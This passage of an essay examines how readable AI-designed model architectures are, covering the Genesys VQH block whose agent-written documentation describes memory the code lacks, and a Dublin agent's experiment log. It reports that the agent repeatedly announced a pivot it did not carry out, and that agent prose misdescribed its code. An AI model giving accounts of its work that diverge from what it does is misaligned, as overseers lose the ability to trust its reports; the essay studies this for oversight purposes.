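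| Let both the root and the memory unit accept the old memories | Information moves forward by up to three positions per block |
| Choose the nearest code, with no other change | The whole model can make at most 512 different predictions |

The second prediction is useful for repairing VQH. The code looks up the previous block's state at the same position, so even a working `h_prev` would connect blocks instead of tokens.

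The third edit would give the model some memory, though far less than the proposal describes. The first block has no old memories to read, and each later block can reach three positions further back than the one before it. With 12 blocks, the last could use tokens up to 33 positions back, while the proposal's formula has no limit.

The limit of 512 in the last row follows from the missing memory. If a block replaces every token's vector with one of 512 codes and uses nothing else, it has only 512 possible outputs. The tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, so many of them would have to share a prediction. A tester could confirm this on an untrained model by feeding in every token and counting the distinct outputs.

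### Looking for the reasons

The last step is to ask why each part is there. VQH uses three time scales, 512 codes, starting values of 0.9 and 0.1 for alpha and beta, a constant of 0.1 in the codebook weights, tanh in the gated layer, and an output matrix. Only the output matrix comes with a specific reason, to restore the original width. The proposal's pseudocode has 256 codes and random starting values, and the constant of 0.1 doesn't appear in the proposal.

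The reasons for values in the code may be recorded elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues put the agents' dialogues online along with the proposals, reviews, code and training records, which is much more than most projects publish. But their experiments involved 86,000 agent interactions and 2.76 million lines of code, or about 74 interactions and 2,400 lines for every new design. A reader who wants to know where one constant came from has to search through all the drafts. Adding a one-line comment beside each value that isn't in the proposal would take much less work than reconstructing the reason later.

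Tracing a reason back to the research literature is also difficult. The proposal cites six works, but its preprint numbers are placeholders, according to a note at the end. Genesys links each design to its parents, but not to the randomly chosen reference papers and earlier designs that the agents also received as inspiration.

The reviewing agent did recommend ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. These would have exposed the missing memory, but Genesys has no step for running them.

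The paper's account of VQH shows how a mistaken description can spread. Cheng and colleagues adapted their summaries of the five best designs from text the agents had produced. Like the agents' proposal, the VQH summary mentions memory compression and better contextual understanding, but the block has no memory to compress if the printed code is what ran.

### What the Genesys figures measure

Cheng and colleagues want their agents to produce "few but deliberate and interpretable designs", and they present the unit tree as an interpretable picture of the search. They do not analyze qualitatively how intelligible the designs are, and leave that analysis for future work. Their published figures provide only indirect evidence on the question.

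A typical design has about five units and 181 lines of working code, slightly shorter than a human one, and a reader can finish it in an afternoon. But length doesn't reliably show how hard a design is to understand. VQH is short, yet its main fault depends on how two classes interact.

Named units help readers most when they recur across designs. A reader who knows what RMSNorm does can skip it in the next design. In Genesys, a few units like this are very common, but the median unit appears in only one design. Readers therefore meet many names that they can't have learned from other designs.

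In a leave-one-out test by Cheng and colleagues, a classifier that predicts a design's score band from its unit names reached an F1 of 0.658. This is modest evidence that the names aren't arbitrary, but a name can predict a score without describing what the code computes. For example, designs descended from Mamba2 may keep "Mamba" in their unit names and also inherit some of its performance.

Similar figures for individual benchmarks need to be interpreted even more carefully. On LAMBADA the classifier reached 0.999, but 1,059 of the 1,060 designs were in the same score band, so there was almost no variation to predict.

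Researchers could test intelligibility directly by giving engineers Genesys blocks and human-written blocks of similar length, and asking for predictions like those in the table of edits. Half of the blocks would have their unit names replaced with neutral labels. The results would show how well the engineers understand the code and how much the names help or mislead them.

### The Dublin log

Safdar and Saadeldin, at University College Dublin, kept a record much better suited to tracing reasons. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, their single agent improved an image model in which attention compares channels (the different values the network holds for each position) but never positions. They chose this unusual constraint partly so that the agent couldn't rely on familiar recipes.

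Before each of the roughly 100 experiments, the agent had to log its motivation, the exact change, and how many parameters and how much computing the change would require. After the first phase, it also had to cite an earlier result or declare that the idea was its own extrapolation. It added the outcome after the run. If accuracy improved, the agent saved the change in version control. Otherwise it undid the change but kept the log entry.

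The agent wrote its motivation before it knew the result, so a later reader can be sure it didn't adjust the reason to fit. From the recorded failures, the next researcher can also learn what not to try again. The record seems to have helped the agent as well. When Safdar and Saadeldin briefly dropped the template to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse.

Since each experiment changed one thing, a reader can use the log to see how much each change added to the total gain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 percentage points. The first accepted change, which added a feed-forward layer to each attention block, accounted for 21.41 points, or about 80% of the gain. Better training settings added 2.58 points. Switching to SwiGLU, the gated layer with Swish, added 0.12 points, which could easily be chance because the project didn't measure how much results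 vary between repeated runs.

These shares depend on the order of the changes. When the agent removed the feed-forward layer in a later experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.07 points, presumably because other parts of the network had taken over much of its function by then. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader needs the full log to see them together. Summaries lose this kind of detail and can introduce errors. One table caption in the paper attributes most of the smaller gains to code changes guided by the literature, but in the table itself such changes account for only about a quarter of those gains.

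A recorded reason for a design choice can also stop being valid when the model or data changes. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100 with a larger model. Removing drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training, raised accuracy by 0.46 points in the first setup and lowered it by 0.60 in the second. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after people told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend labeling each finding with the model size, data and training length under which it held.

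The log is less reliable as an explanation of the agent's behavior. Near the end, the agent found a small improvement based on a more efficient form of attention, then tried five variations on it, all of which failed. In its log entries, it repeatedly proposed a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but each time it followed with another small variation. It tried a different operator only on the sixth attempt, which also failed, and the researchers ended the project there. An overseer who read only the stated intentions would have expected a change of direction much earlier.

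The agent's log should also be kept with a record of human interventions. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine, including the original brief, permission to search the literature and edit code, and the decision to stop. Before the last phase, they gave the agent five example directions, and it tried adaptations of all five. Someone who read only the agent's log might think it had chosen those directions itself.

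Safdar and Saadeldin describe the version history as a compact audit trail and the entries as dense and honest. They studied one run of one agent and did not test whether outside readers could understand the final design from the log. Still, the log shows why somebody made a particular change, which VQH's documentation mostly can't.

### Opaque weights

Readable code may be of little use because most of what a language model does depends on its trained parameters. The code for the gated feed-forward layer fits in ten lines, but nobody can tell from them what a trained copy has learned. Similarly, the VQH code contains a codebook with 512 entries but doesn't show which tokens end up near which entry.

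The code sets limits that hold whatever the parameters are. If the output at position t depends only on the token at t, training cannot make the block use earlier tokens. An interpretability researcher who knows this can rule out any explanation that relies on the block using them, without examining the trained model. Causality, which prevents an output from depending on later tokens, is a limit of the same kind. So is the absence of any loop that would let a model reason at length without producing text.

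A unit's code limits what the unit can compute, but the usefulness of those limits varies greatly between designs. Ordinary attention lets any position use any earlier one, so its code rules out very little, and researchers still have to study the parameters. Readable code is therefore not enough, but studying the parameters would be harder if researchers also had to guess which operations use them.

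### Explanations from another model

If people struggle to read a design, they could ask a language model to explain it. This takes little effort, and current models read code well enough that refusing their help would be foolish. A model could probably derive the four equations for VQH in a minute or two.

A model also wrote VQH's documentation, which is fluent and detailed but apparently wrong about the memory. An explanation is more trustworthy if its author can't see the proposal or the comments and so can't repeat them. Like the tests, the explanation should come from a separate model call.

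Even then, the explanation needs a test. GPT-5.4 missed many of the known mismatches between papers and code, so if a model of that strength found no mismatches, that would not show that the explanation is correct. Predictions are easier to verify than prose. The explaining model can list what would happen to the output if someone changed an earlier token, doubled a parameter or deleted a line, and a program can try each of these. For example, changing an earlier word would refute the claim that VQH remembers earlier words, because the output for later words would stay the same.

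This takes over much of the reader's work, but a person still has to choose which properties matter. An explanation can also pass every test and still leave out a fact that an overseer needed.

### What readable code costs

Readable code can be slow. To plan their computing budget, Cheng and colleagues timed the training of a standard GPT with specialized fast routines and of a plain version without them. At 125 million parameters, training took 54 minutes with the routines and 146 minutes without them. At 14 million parameters, the plain version took almost four times as long. Slowdowns of this size would be unacceptable in a large pretraining run.

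The usual approach is to keep two versions of the code, a plain one for readers and a fast one for training. Zamba2's plain version contained an error that may not exist in its fast one. If so, a reader who studied the plain code would have misunderstood what the fast code does. The two versions therefore need an automatic comparison whenever either changes, using sequences long enough to run every part of the code.

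Traceable changes may also slow the search. In the Dublin project, the agent tested one change at a time and always built on the best design so far. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this is a greedy search, which accepts only immediate improvements. It can't go back to an earlier design or combine two ideas that failed separately but might work together. After 13 experiments, only six of the next 29 succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points each. They propose letting the agent develop several designs in parallel and sometimes combine ideas that had failed on their own. If each branch kept its own log, a reader could still follow the reasons, though the search would need more computing and the record would be longer. They haven't yet tested whether this finds better designs.

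Code can sometimes be made more readable without reducing what it can compute. Rewriting VQH as its four equations, for example, would remove the dead memory code and shrink the block by about a third. It would also make it obvious, before anyone trained the model, that the block has no memory.
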